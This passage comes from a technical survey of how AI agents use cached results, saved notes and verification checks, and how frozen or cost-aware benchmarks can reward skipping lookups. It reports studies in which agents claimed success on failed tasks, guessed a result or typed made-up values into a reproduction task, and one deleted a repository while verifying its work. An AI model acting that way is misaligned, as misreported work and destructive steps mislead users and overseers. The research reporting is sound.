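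These experiments show that agents often skip lookups, that cheaper settings can make this worse, and that a price on tokens can make skipping the better strategy when the answer key is frozen. None of them shows that a leaderboard caused an agent to search less. Meanwhile, Amani and colleagues found that the share of user prompts that led to a web search rose steadily across the consumer chat platforms they studied. Cost-aware leaderboards spread during the same years, so any pressure they put on developers to cut searches was not strong enough to reverse that trend.

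## Agents that rely on saved notes, earlier experience and cached results

Besides what they know from training, many agents save what they learn while working so that they can skip the same lookup next time. They use three kinds of store.

| Store | What it holds | When the agent reuses it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | Short statements, such as "The museum closes at 5 p.m. on Thursdays" | At the start of each session, or when a request seems related | The fact changes and nobody rewrites the note |
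| Records of earlier tasks | Steps that worked, such as the tool calls that booked a museum ticket | When a similar task comes up | The website or tool changes |
| Tool caches | Results of tool calls, such as the text of the museum's web page | When the agent repeats a call before the saved result expires | The page changes before the result expires |

A tool cache, unlike a prompt cache, replaces the lookup. This can be hard to spot in a trace because the agent calls its search tool as usual, though the text returned may be a week old.

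### Expiry times

Developers limit the age of cached results with an *expiry time*, or time to live. A longer expiry time avoids more lookups but gives the facts more time to change.

Suppose again that λ is 0.5 per year for the museum's hours. The cache fetches the page again whenever its copy expires, and people ask about the closing time steadily throughout the year. If the expiry time is *T*, the copy's age when someone asks is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. Averaging the earlier formula, 1 − e^(−λ*t*), over those ages gives

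share of answers out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

This is close to λ*T*/2 when λ*T* is small.

| Expiry time | Lookups per year | Answers out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 0.07% |
| 30 days | 12 | 2.0% |
| 1 year | 1 | 21% |

Switching from daily to monthly lookups removes 97% of them and makes about 2% of the answers wrong, which may be a good trade. Switching from monthly to yearly saves only 11 more lookups and makes about a fifth of the answers wrong. On a benchmark whose facts never change, λ is zero and no answer goes stale, so a developer who tunes a cache on it has no reason to let anything expire.

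In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) tested expiry times on data that changes. They simulated a company's software licenses, staff accounts, prices and contracts, and logged every change. This let them identify *freshness errors*, answers that were correct when the system fetched the data but wrong when the agent gave them. Cached license assignments and account statuses expired after one day, prices after seven and contract terms after 30. One model answered 180 questions under each condition.

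| | Cache built 1 day earlier | Cache built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Data refreshed on expiry | 7 freshness errors | 4 freshness errors |
| Data never refreshed | 7 freshness errors | 45 freshness errors |

After 28 days, overall accuracy was 36.7% without refreshes and 65.0% with them. License assignments and account status accounted for 25 of the 45 errors without refreshes, but caused none when the system refreshed them daily. Contract terms caused no errors at 28 days with or without refreshes, because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the expiry time multiplied by the rate of change, which is the λ*T* in the formula above. They did not measure what the refreshes cost, and because the data was simulated, the error counts do not show how common such errors are in real companies.

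### Reusing answers to similar questions

A simple tool cache returns a saved result only when the agent repeats exactly the same call. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. A language model sorts calls by type, with default expiry times of one minute for real-time data, five minutes for computed results and an hour for static knowledge. The system doesn't cache anything that expires within a minute, or any call that performs an action, such as sending a message.

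A *semantic cache* also reuses results for questions with different wording. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a saved result if the new question's numbers are close enough to an old question's. "When does the museum close on Thursday?" and "Thursday museum closing time" can share one lookup.

Similar questions can need different answers. Ruan, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Cortex*, give the example of a question about the nutritional content of apples matching one about Apple's share price. Their system has a small language model check each match before reusing the result. The same model rates how long a result should stay valid, from 1 to 10, which affects when it expires. A result naming the painter of the *Mona Lisa* gets a 10, one naming the current US president a 5, and one giving today's weather in Paris a 1.

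*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) tested semantic caches on real web pages, collected for 8,072 questions and fetched again at intervals of up to a week. The paper's own cache, FreshCache, saves answers, lists of search results and page text separately, and estimates the chance that each is out of date before reusing it. It reuses an answer only if that chance is at most 10%. If the chance is higher, it may still reuse the list of search results, which saves the search fee, and read the pages again. The table shows results after 24 hours.

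| Type of cache | Searches saved | Reused results whose pages had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed expiry times | 72% | 14.9% |
| Answers, search results and pages, fixed expiry times | 99% | 23.1% |
| FreshCache with a simple decay formula | 98% | 3.3% |
| FreshCache with a trained risk model | 97% | 0.1% |

The cache that saved the most searches also had the highest share of changed pages. It would look slightly better than both versions of FreshCache on a test with a frozen answer key.

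The last column overstates the number of wrong answers, because a language model judged that only 34.3% of the page changes affected the answer. The measure also leaves out cases where the cache matches a question to the wrong saved answer. The trained version may not do as well elsewhere, since it reused far fewer results on two outside question sets.

### Savings measured on unchanging tasks

Other studies of caching report large savings, but they tested tasks in which cached results could not go out of date. Zhai and colleagues cut response time by up to 34% on film recommendation tasks, where more than 40% of the tool calls were repeats, and by up to 23% on factual questions. They also used artificial workloads of 1,000 requests and did not measure how many reused results were out of date.

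Ruan and colleagues served more than 85% of search requests from the cache, with almost the same accuracy as without it. Their questions came from fixed sets such as HotpotQA. They also simulated the surges of interest that follow news events, but with HotpotQA questions, so the correct answers stayed the same. One of their real examples of a surge, the death of Elizabeth II, made many saved answers about the British monarchy wrong.

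*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reuse plans instead of answers. After an agent completes a task, a small model removes names and numbers from the record, leaving a general plan. When a similar task arrives, a cheap model adapts the saved plan, so the agent does not need an expensive model to write a new one. This cut costs by 50% on average and kept about 97% of the accuracy. On GAIA, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell from 37.6% to 37.0%.

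Plan caching is less likely than answer caching to produce stale answers, because the saved plan leaves out the facts and the agent still has to find them. But a plan can fail when a website or tool changes. Zhang and colleagues tested plan caching on fixed tasks with reference answers, and did not change the tools between saving a plan and reusing it. A leaderboard with the same kind of tasks would record the 76% saving on GAIA but would not measure the risk that a saved plan fails after such a change.

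### Six notes and two checks

An agent with more notes than it can verify has to choose which ones to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, August 2026) studies that choice. In the study, an agent inherits six one-line notes about a business, each linked to its source record. It can open two of those records before choosing among five actions.

According to the decisive note, a targeted discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. In the main test, a later record has lifted the ban, but nobody has updated the note. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting. An agent that relies on the outdated note is too cautious, while one that opens the note's source also sees the newer record and learns that the discount is now allowed.

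The six models in the first two runs opened the decisive record in 20% and 23% of episodes. Two records chosen at random would have included it 33% of the time. When the note contained no ban, the models opened its source in 67% and 73% of episodes. The models were therefore less likely to check the note when it seemed to settle the question.

The agents followed the outdated note in 77% of decisions in the first run, 75% in the second, and 63% in a further run with ten other models. They erred almost entirely in choosing what to check. In the first run, they made the correct decision in all 32 episodes where they opened the decisive record, but in only 2 of the 118 where they did not.

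Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to the decisive record. Correct decisions in the first run rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. Across six runs covering all sixteen models, the gain ranged from 61 to 81 points. The smallest gain came from a supplier-selection scenario whose text contained a contradictory deadline, and a corrected version gave a gain of 73 points. The agents opened two records either way, so a count of tool calls would show no difference between good and bad choices of which records to open.

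The redirection relied on the experimenter knowing which note mattered, so it measures how much better choices could help, but developers could not use it as a method. Without that knowledge, it still worked to simply tell agents to prefer notes that state a limit or ban on one of the actions under consideration. In a set of six notes with three such limits, one of them outdated, this instruction raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150.

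That result probably overstates how well the instruction would work elsewhere. An agent that followed it and picked two of the three notes at random would check the outdated one two times in three. The outdated note also banned the most tempting action, which made it an obvious one to check. When agents had only one check, those given the instruction chose the outdated note in 44% of episodes, compared with 33% by chance. The instruction helps agents find notes that matter to the decision, but not necessarily those that are out of date.

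Adding the date of the latest source record to every note did not help. Correct decisions fell by an estimated 4 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Three of the notes had newer records, and the dates did not show which change mattered.

A larger budget did help.

| Records the agent may open | Opened the decisive record | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
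| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Cutting the limit from four checks to two would halve a developer's spending on checks, but in this experiment it would also reduce the chance of catching the outdated note from 89% to 17%. When the ban was still in force, redirecting the check changed the share of correct decisions by only 0.7 and 2.0 percentage points in the first two runs. A benchmark in which every note is still correct would therefore favor the lower limit.

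The experiment deliberately made the decisive note stale, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

### Updates already in the conversation

Agents can miss a change even when they don't need to look anything up. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave models long conversation histories that contained both an old fact and a later statement that made it invalid without explicitly cancelling it. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for help planning the week's commute, the assistant should not suggest cycling.

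The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with three questions for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models tested without extra memory software, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly. Gemini's results depended heavily on the wording of the question and on whether the later statement concerned the same fact or a related one.

| Type of question | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
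|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Asks for help that depends on the fact | 71% | 55% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |

Unlike the models in *STALE*, Nakayashiki's agents almost always followed the newer record once they had seen it. A likely reason is that the archive labeled that record as a replacement, while the models in *STALE* had to work out for themselves that the new information replaced the old. More lookups would not have helped those models, because they already had the new information.

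Memory software often has the same weakness. LightMem, the best of the existing systems that Chao and colleagues tested, usually found the old note that a new statement contradicted, but it marked only 3.3% of those old notes for updating. *PACMI* (2026) explains that a search by relevance still finds stale notes because they can remain highly relevant to the user's request. It proposes recording which notes depend on which. If a user moves to another city, the system can then recheck its saved restaurant suggestions and keep the old address only as history.

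Chao and colleagues also built CUPMem, a system that reviews old notes whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The agent spends compute on this review when it saves information, before anyone asks a question that depends on it.

### Experience that replaces a lookup

Successful experience can also make agents less likely to check. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models with a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a calendar event listed its participants under "attendees" or "guests". An agent completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other one. A comparison group did only the second task. Agents could always find the current documentation with one search.

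The services gave no error when an agent used the old format. The calendar accepted an event with "attendees", ignored the unfamiliar field and saved the event without any participants.

| Documentation | No experience | Up-to-date experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% success | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% success | 100% | 23% |

When agents needed the documentation, those without experience looked it up in 70% to 100% of runs. Agents with the earlier task still in their conversation looked it up in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was out of date. Some agents failed even when the tool's description listed the new field. When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that it had done the task.

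The success rate of agents with outdated experience fell as that experience grew, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Agents that kept their experience as saved notes or scripts did better, searching the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, but outdated experience still lowered their success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies. With complete documentation and outdated experience, agents succeeded 46% of the time without any remedy. A notice that the service had changed raised the success rate only to 50%. Telling agents to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction appeared beside the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction appeared in the system prompt (the general instructions at the start of a conversation). The instruction also helped little when the documentation was incomplete,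 because the answer was missing from it.

Checking the result was more dependable. The researchers told agents to read back what the service had saved and correct any mistakes. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation, using an average of 6.5 model calls per task, and to 69% with incomplete documentation, using 10.6. Agents with up-to-date experience needed about 3.

Checking the documentation is worthwhile only if tools sometimes change. When the agent's experience was still valid, it already succeeded every time, so telling it to read the documentation could not improve accuracy. The instruction raised the number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and input tokens by 40%.

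The researchers also found that agents copy checks from their records. When they replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one, success after a change was 88% if the record included reading back the result and 58% if it omitted this step. A developer who shortens saved records to reduce token costs could therefore remove the steps that prompt an agent to check.

### Outdated instruction files

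Agents recover more easily when what they find plainly contradicts their notes. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied the files that tell coding agents how to test and navigate a software project. A survey they cite found possibly outdated references in such files in 23% of 356 projects. Their own experiment used three real instructions that had become outdated when developers moved files: a test command, the location of some code and a procedure for adding a component. In 732 runs, two Claude models fixed bugs with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed.

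The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions. They tried an outdated path in 133 runs and found the right one in 130 of those, usually within two more calls. None of the tasks depended on the outdated code location, so the agents never used it.

The clearest increase in tool calls came from the outdated test command. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 7.8 calls per task with it and 5.8 with the corrected version. The researchers consider this result exploratory, and they could not detect an overall difference in the other cases. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first attempt to verify the fix ran no tests, although the tool reported success. A count of verification calls would include those attempts.

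The agents had evidence that something was wrong, since the old folder no longer existed. With Xu and colleagues' calendar, the agent could see an error only by reading back the saved event. An outdated note that causes a visible failure may raise the cost without changing the accuracy score, while a silent failure can let the agent finish quickly and cheaply with the wrong result.

None of the agents corrected the instruction file, and they told the user about the problem in the final message of only 21 of the 133 affected runs. The next agent to need the same instruction would therefore have to work around the problem again.

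## When skipping a check is efficient and when it games the score

If a developer removes half of an agent's checks and its benchmark score stays the same, the checks may have been redundant, or the benchmark may have contained nothing for them to catch. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations, and the developer cannot tell from the score alone which one applies.

### Checks that add cost but no accuracy

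In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave 24 small programming tasks to several open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model then rated 2,801 traces from the open-weight models for redundant verification, meaning steps that, without any new evidence, re-established something the agent already knew.

| Level of redundant verification | Runs | Median cost, relative to level 0 | Tool calls |
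|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,585 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 1 | 835 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 168 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 3 or more | 213 | 18.3 | 15 |

The success rate was between 86% and 97% at every level and did not rise with more checking. In the longest loop, Kimi K2.6 reran a test suite six times after it had passed.

The eighteenfold difference probably overstates what the checks cost, since tool calls rose only 2.5-fold. The table pools runs from two scaffolds. One, Claude Code, cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as the other, and about half of its tool calls were test runs, so it may account for many of the expensive runs. The study's experiments with prompt wording give a fairer estimate. When the prompt demanded certainty, agents typically made one or two more calls after the tests had passed, but did not succeed more often. For Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the cost per solved task rose 2.7-fold, before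 any discount for cached text.

Search agents waste calls by returning to a source that has stopped working. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions from HotpotQA and a search tool that sometimes returned unrelated paragraphs. When asked, the agents called 97% to 100% of the broken tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Telling the smaller models how many actions they had left mostly made them wait until the last one to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit from 8 actions to 16, these agents made about twice as many calls to the broken tool and did no better. A scaffold rule that forced an answer after five useless results in a row did help, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate from 50% to 60% across six patterns of tool failure.

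*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that extra checks sometimes lowered accuracy, because redundant reviews produced conflicting judgments. The paper compared several ways of having language models review an answer, including majority votes, debates and a separate judge. A single review could multiply the cost by up to 53. The paper's own system reviews only the steps where an error would do the most damage, starting with the last step and then the first. Its accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no review, which supports using a few well-placed checks rather than none.

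In all three studies, the wasted checks were unlikely to give the agent any information it lacked. Telling an agent to cut back, however, removes useful calls too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, measured this on 2,250 tasks involving calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures. Models used tools too readily by default: Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, and calculated

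accuracy lost per call saved = fall in accuracy ÷ fall in average calls per task

They also trained a small classifier that reads a model's internal state before the model replies and predicts whether it needs the tool. The scaffold then starts the model's reply with a sentence stating that prediction. The table shows percentage points lost per call saved, averaged over six models.

| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
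|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use tools sparingly | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
| Classifier | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

Both methods saved about half a call per task, but the instruction lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and the classifier by 1.7. If a call costs 1 cent, following the instruction on hard tasks is worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth less than about 3 cents. With the classifier, the break-even value is about 29 cents.

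The classifier learns which calls are necessary from fixed answers. Sun and colleagues labeled a call unnecessary if the model could answer correctly without it. Their factual questions range from the capital of France to invented people and events. If the training answers were outdated, they would bias the classifier against useful lookups.

### Checks that fixed tests reward

The link between checking and success in HAL's AssistantBench traces also appears on two other benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to look for explicit checks in 1,634 traces. Runs with a check were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. CORE-Bench, in the last row, asks agents to reproduce published research by running the original code.

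| Benchmark | What counted as a check | Success with check | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Writing and passing a test of its own | 50.2% | 26.9% |
| AssistantBench | Confirming a key result with a second source | 76.7% | 55.3% |
| CORE-Bench | Producing the required files before the report | 30.0% | 26.5% |

These are correlations, and the SciCode one is especially likely to exaggerate the benefit of checking. A test counted only if the agent's code passed it, which favors runs where the code already worked. To establish a cause, researchers would have to replay runs from a saved point with one step changed, which the HAL team could not afford to do. Weinberger and Hozez found almost no correlation between redundant checks and success, but their agents already solved about 96% of the tasks under the standard prompt, so checks had little room to improve the results.

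Experiments that add checks to the same agents give stronger evidence. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 designs with seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. The best value came from a separate, inexpensive critic model that ran its own tests and reported any faults to the agent, which then fixed them. On Terminal-Bench, this raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost by 13% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.6 points and cost by at most 4%.

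In one task, MiniMax M2.5 wrote a pattern for finding dates in log files, tested it and said the work was finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the IP address. The pattern missed that date, and the agent corrected the pattern.

Having agents recheck their own work was less efficient. Designs that rejected an agent's first attempt to finish raised costs on Terminal-Bench by 60% to 76% and scores by 2.1 to 6.0 points. Checking can also break something that works. When told to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test and failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

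The critic's benefit shrinks with each round of review. In the table, the cost without review is an estimate from the study's cost ratios, and the last column divides each increase in cost by the increase in accuracy.

| Review on Terminal-Bench | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | Cost of each extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | about $0.40 | |
| One round | 62.7% | $0.47 | about $1 |
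| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | about $5 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | about $32 |

The half-point gain from the last two rounds may be chance. The second round helped some models and hurt others, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowering Kimi K2.7 Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Still, none of the four settings dominates another on cost and score, so a developer who pays for review gets a higher measured score.

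Fixed tests reward checks like these because the agent and the grader both run the program, and its correct behavior stays the same after the benchmark's release. When a museum lookup is graded against an old key, the agent may find current information that no longer matches the key.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The usual short version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

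Accuracy on a fixed answer key is a reasonable measure of an agent if the developer built it for users and tested it afterwards. Accuracy becomes a target if the developer removes the agent's checks one at a time, reruns the benchmark, and keeps every change that lowers the cost without lowering the score.

| Check | Score if removed | Accuracy in use if removed | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
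| Rerunning tests that passed, with no edit since | Same | Same | Remove |
| Running the tests after the last edit | Falls | Falls | Keep |
| Opening the museum's website | Same or higher | Falls | Remove |

The procedure makes the right decision about both kinds of code test. It removes the museum lookup on the same evidence it uses to remove the repeated tests, without the developer having to think about museums. A cost column adds to the pressure to remove the lookup, because a lookup that leaves the score unchanged doesn't hurt the agent's standing on an accuracy-only leaderboard but does when the leaderboard also shows cost.

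A different cost measure does not solve this. Weinberger and Hozez recommend cost per successful task, which stops an agent from looking efficient by giving up early. But success still means passing the benchmark's tests, and the measure can favor a setting that solves fewer tasks. On 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low effort, for $1.76 per solved task, and 19 at high effort, for $2.32. A ranking by cost per success would put the low-effort setting first.

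### What the lookups respond to

A single trace doesn't show why an agent skipped a lookup, but the pattern across many questions can. Skipping is efficient if the agent looks things up more often when the information is more likely to have changed and when mistakes would do more harm. It is gaming if the agent's lookups depend only on what earns points under the answer key.

By the value-of-information principle, a lookup is worthwhile when the chance that it corrects the answer, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of the lookup. Suppose an agent learned a museum's closing time a year ago, there is a 39% chance that it has changed since, and a lookup costs 2 cents. For a visitor who would waste $20 on a trip to a closed museum, the lookup saves $7.80 on average. For someone playing a quiz with 1 cent at stake, it saves about 0.4 cents on average, so it is not worth making.

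Two more invented agents, Maple and Oak, behave differently on such questions. The table shows how often each one makes a lookup.

| Question | Maple | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Who painted the *Mona Lisa*? | 0% | 0% |
| When did this small museum open? (neither agent has a stored answer) | 100% | 100% |
| When does the museum close, for a quiz? | 5% | 0% |
| When does the museum close, for a visit today? | 95% | 0% |

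A benchmark with only the first two questions would not distinguish the agents, and an outdated answer key for the closing time would favor Oak. Maple's pattern is efficient, while Oak searches only where a fixed answer key gives it points for doing so.

An evaluator applying the criterion to real agents would have to vary the chance of change and the stakes separately while keeping the wording as similar as possible. Existing experiments cover parts of this. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast responded well to the chance of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse in Phukan and colleagues' test with a closed museum. It searched for the direct question but not for the itinerary, where a mistake would do at least as much harm.

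### Agents that are told the odds

In the simplest experiment by Ding and colleagues, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box before choosing, but each check multiplies its reward by γ. If γ is 0.9, an agent that is 95% sure of a box should choose it without checking, because that earns 0.95 of the prize on average, while checking first leaves at most 0.9.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference policy in 94% of games when it was given each box's probability, and in 23% when it was not. With reasoning turned off, it followed the policy in 20% of games even when it was given the probabilities.

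Given the corrected estimate of its own knowledge, the same model searched more on the PopQA questions when the penalty for searching was low and less when it was high. Without the estimate, it tended to answer whenever it had a plausible candidate. The estimate raised the average reward slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. Searching every time was more accurate than using the estimate, 57.8% against 51.2%, but earned a reward of only 0.213 because the search penalty in this experiment was high.

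In a third experiment, the model had to read data files in unknown formats. It could test its assumptions about the format first or just run its code. After reinforcement learning with costs included in the reward, it still tested an assumption first every time, even when running the code had the lower cost. It adapted when it was given odds for the format based on the file's name. The predictor that supplied these odds was right only about 67% of the time, so rough estimates can still help.

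For the museum, a developer could tell the agent how old its stored answer is and roughly how often opening hours change. These figures would have to come from records of real changes, not from an old answer key.

### Three cases

If an agent's tests have passed since its last edit, skipping another run is efficient, even if a bug would do serious damage. The code has not changed, so another run would almost certainly give the same result. The exception is a test that passes on some runs and fails on others, because a second run then provides new information. If the agent edits the code again, a new fault becomes more likely and it should rerun the tests.

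Kapoor and colleagues found a clear case of gaming in CORE-Bench. An agent running on o4-mini had to run a paper's code and report which scheduling method used the most energy. It could not complete the simulations, so it named the method it thought would typically use the most. Another agent, running on DeepSeek V3, typed made-up values into the program after errors stopped it from running. The task was meant to check a published result, so someone who asked for a reproduction would get a guess instead. The agent can gain from guessing only because the grader compares its report with recorded results and does not check how the agent produced it.

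The broken search tool is a harder case. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions. Left to itself, it answered only one of them. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues forced it to answer after the fifth result, it got 114 right. Stopping there was efficient, because the agent had made a serious attempt to search and further searches had little chance of helping. But the other 170 answers were wrong, so giving all 284 answers is better for users than giving none only if a wrong answer does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

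Much depends on whether the agent admits that it is answering from memory. If the museum's website is down, "5 p.m. as of last year, but I couldn't confirm it" is a useful reply. A plain "5 p.m." could mislead the visitor, but a grader that looks only for the time gives both answers the same point. The same study found that permission to answer from memory can make an agent stop too soon. Among the questions where the search tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B with that permission answered 55% before it had seen a real result.

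Some skipped checks are mistakes that neither improve efficiency nor game the score. Weinberger and Hozez tried a prompt that told coding agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. On well-specified tasks, it did not reduce useful checking. On one task with an ambiguous description, Claude Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five under the standard prompt, because it had not read a requirements file in the repository. Skipping this check was inefficient because the agent had most reason to check when the description was ambiguous. It also didn't game the score, because an ordinary fixed test caught the mistake and the score fell.

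### Intent and responsibility

"Gaming" usually implies intent, as when a developer submits an agent with its lookups turned off and sells the same agent with them turned on. But a developer who removes checks one at a time and watches the score could submit an identical agent without intending to mislead anyone. A buyer who relies on the result is equally misinformed in both cases, so the criterion is based on behavior rather than intent. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. Leaderboard operators can discourage deliberate gaming by requiring developers to disclose their settings, but disclosure does not help a developer who doesn't know that the answer key is old.

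Developers can reasonably be held responsible because they know what their product is for and how serious its mistakes are, and they can test it on questions whose answers have changed. The argument for holding the benchmark's designer responsible is that developers compete. If one developer keeps a lookup that earns no points under the answer key, others can drop it and rank higher, while the designer can change the incentive for everyone at once. Designers also choose how heavily to penalize each kind of failure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero to both an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

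Often neither the benchmark's designers nor the agent's developer added the cost column. HAL, for example, added one to GAIA, whose designers wanted to test whether an agent could find an answer and had no reason to consider whether its lookups were worth the money. Adding a price to such a benchmark changes what developers gain by skipping a lookup, so the leaderboard operator who adds it shares responsibility for checking that the answer key is up to date. The developer remains responsible for the agent that users get, including any lookup removed because it did not help the score.

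## Answer keys that are kept up to date

A leaderboard operator can get the museum's new closing time into the answer key in several ways. People can recheck the old questions or write new ones, a program can look up each answer again, or a language model can write questions from the live web on the day of the test. Any of these methods can stop the key from marking current answers wrong, but only some can show how often an agent gives a stale answer.

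### Rechecking old questions by hand

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose answers people review regularly. At release, a quarter of the questions had answers that never change, a quarter had answers that change over several years, and a quarter had answers that change within about a year. The rest had false premises that the model had to point out. Each question has a date for its next review. To make updates easier, the team left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

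The FreshLLMs project page lists a new version for most weeks from late February to October 2024 and includes a request for readers to report mistakes. A later copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists no version between December 18, 2024 and February 3, 2025, so the answer key went almost seven weeks without an update. Vu and colleagues advise researchers to test models as soon as possible after an update.

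Models can recall many of the answers even though the key is kept up to date. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that recent models without internet access scored 55.3% to 74.3% on FreshQA overall, and 34.4% to 47.4% on its fast-changing questions. An agent that never searched could therefore look like good value on a chart of accuracy against cost.

Old information can also become correct again. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* had won the Emmy for best drama series in 2020 and had also won the latest one, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer.

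### Issuing new questions

For *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) took about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from news websites' quizzes, posted them every Saturday and accepted entries until the next set came out. In the year to June 2023, GPT-3 answered 44.9% correctly from memory and 66.5% with Google search results. It tended to give outdated answers when the results did not contain enough information. About 12% of the questions, such as where a baseball player in the news was born, did not need recent information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, now lists the test as saturated, which usually means that scores are too high to separate the best models.

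LiveNewsBench automates question writing. Its software starts from Wikipedia's list of current events and collects about five news articles on each one. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires more than one of the articles, along with an answer. The same model answers the question again from the articles, and the software drops the question if the two answers disagree. A person checks part of the test set and rejects about 15% of the questions that reach this stage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one release of about 1,100 questions cost $700, or roughly 60 cents per question, and they plan a new release every quarter.

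The models that did well on FreshQA from memory answered 10.0% to 21.5% of the LiveNewsBench questions correctly without internet access. With up to five searches and five page visits, GPT-5.2's score rose from 21.5% to 74.0%, so a developer who switched off search to save money would lose most of the score.

New questions stop requiring a search as models learn the answers. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds questions from facts that appear in one copy of Wikidata but not in an earlier one. Without searching, two models correctly answered 3.3% and 2.8% of the questions based on changes between May and August 2025, compared with 17.0% and 11.7% of a similar set from late 2021.

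### New facts and changed answers

Neither LiveBrowseComp nor a set of new questions about settled facts tests whether an agent notices that a fact has changed. The table shows how three agents would answer questions about a museum that opened last month and an older one that has moved its closing time from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m.

| Agent's habit | New museum's closing time | Old museum's closing time |
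|---|---|---|
| Never searches | Wrong | 5 p.m., stale |
| Searches only when it has no stored answer | Correct | 5 p.m., stale |
| Searches every time | Correct | 6 p.m., correct |

The last two agents differ only on the question about the old museum. LiveNewsBench avoids such questions by instructing GPT-5.1 not to use answers that may change. *BLINDTOCHANGE* is built from facts that have changed, so it could measure how often agents give outdated answers.

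To calculate this rate, an evaluator needs the old answers as well as the current one. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to get both. Each of its 6,172 questions has fixed wording and a database query that finds the answer in Wikidata. Rerunning the queries updates the key, and the team published keys for December 2021 and December 2023.

One older answer key is not always enough to identify stale answers. When the researchers asked which team Cristiano Ronaldo currently played for, Mistral 7B answered Real Madrid and Llama 2 7B answered Juventus. Ronaldo had left both clubs by December 2021, so an evaluator could not identify these answers as stale from either published key. The evaluator needs a history of answers that goes back at least as far as the model's knowledge.

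### How LiveSearch turns a question into a program

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LiveSearch*, apply the same idea to financial data, with daily updates. They build each question from its answer:

1. The software asks a professional data service for records about a real company, fund, index or interest rate, such as the daily share prices of the carmaker Beijing Automotive.
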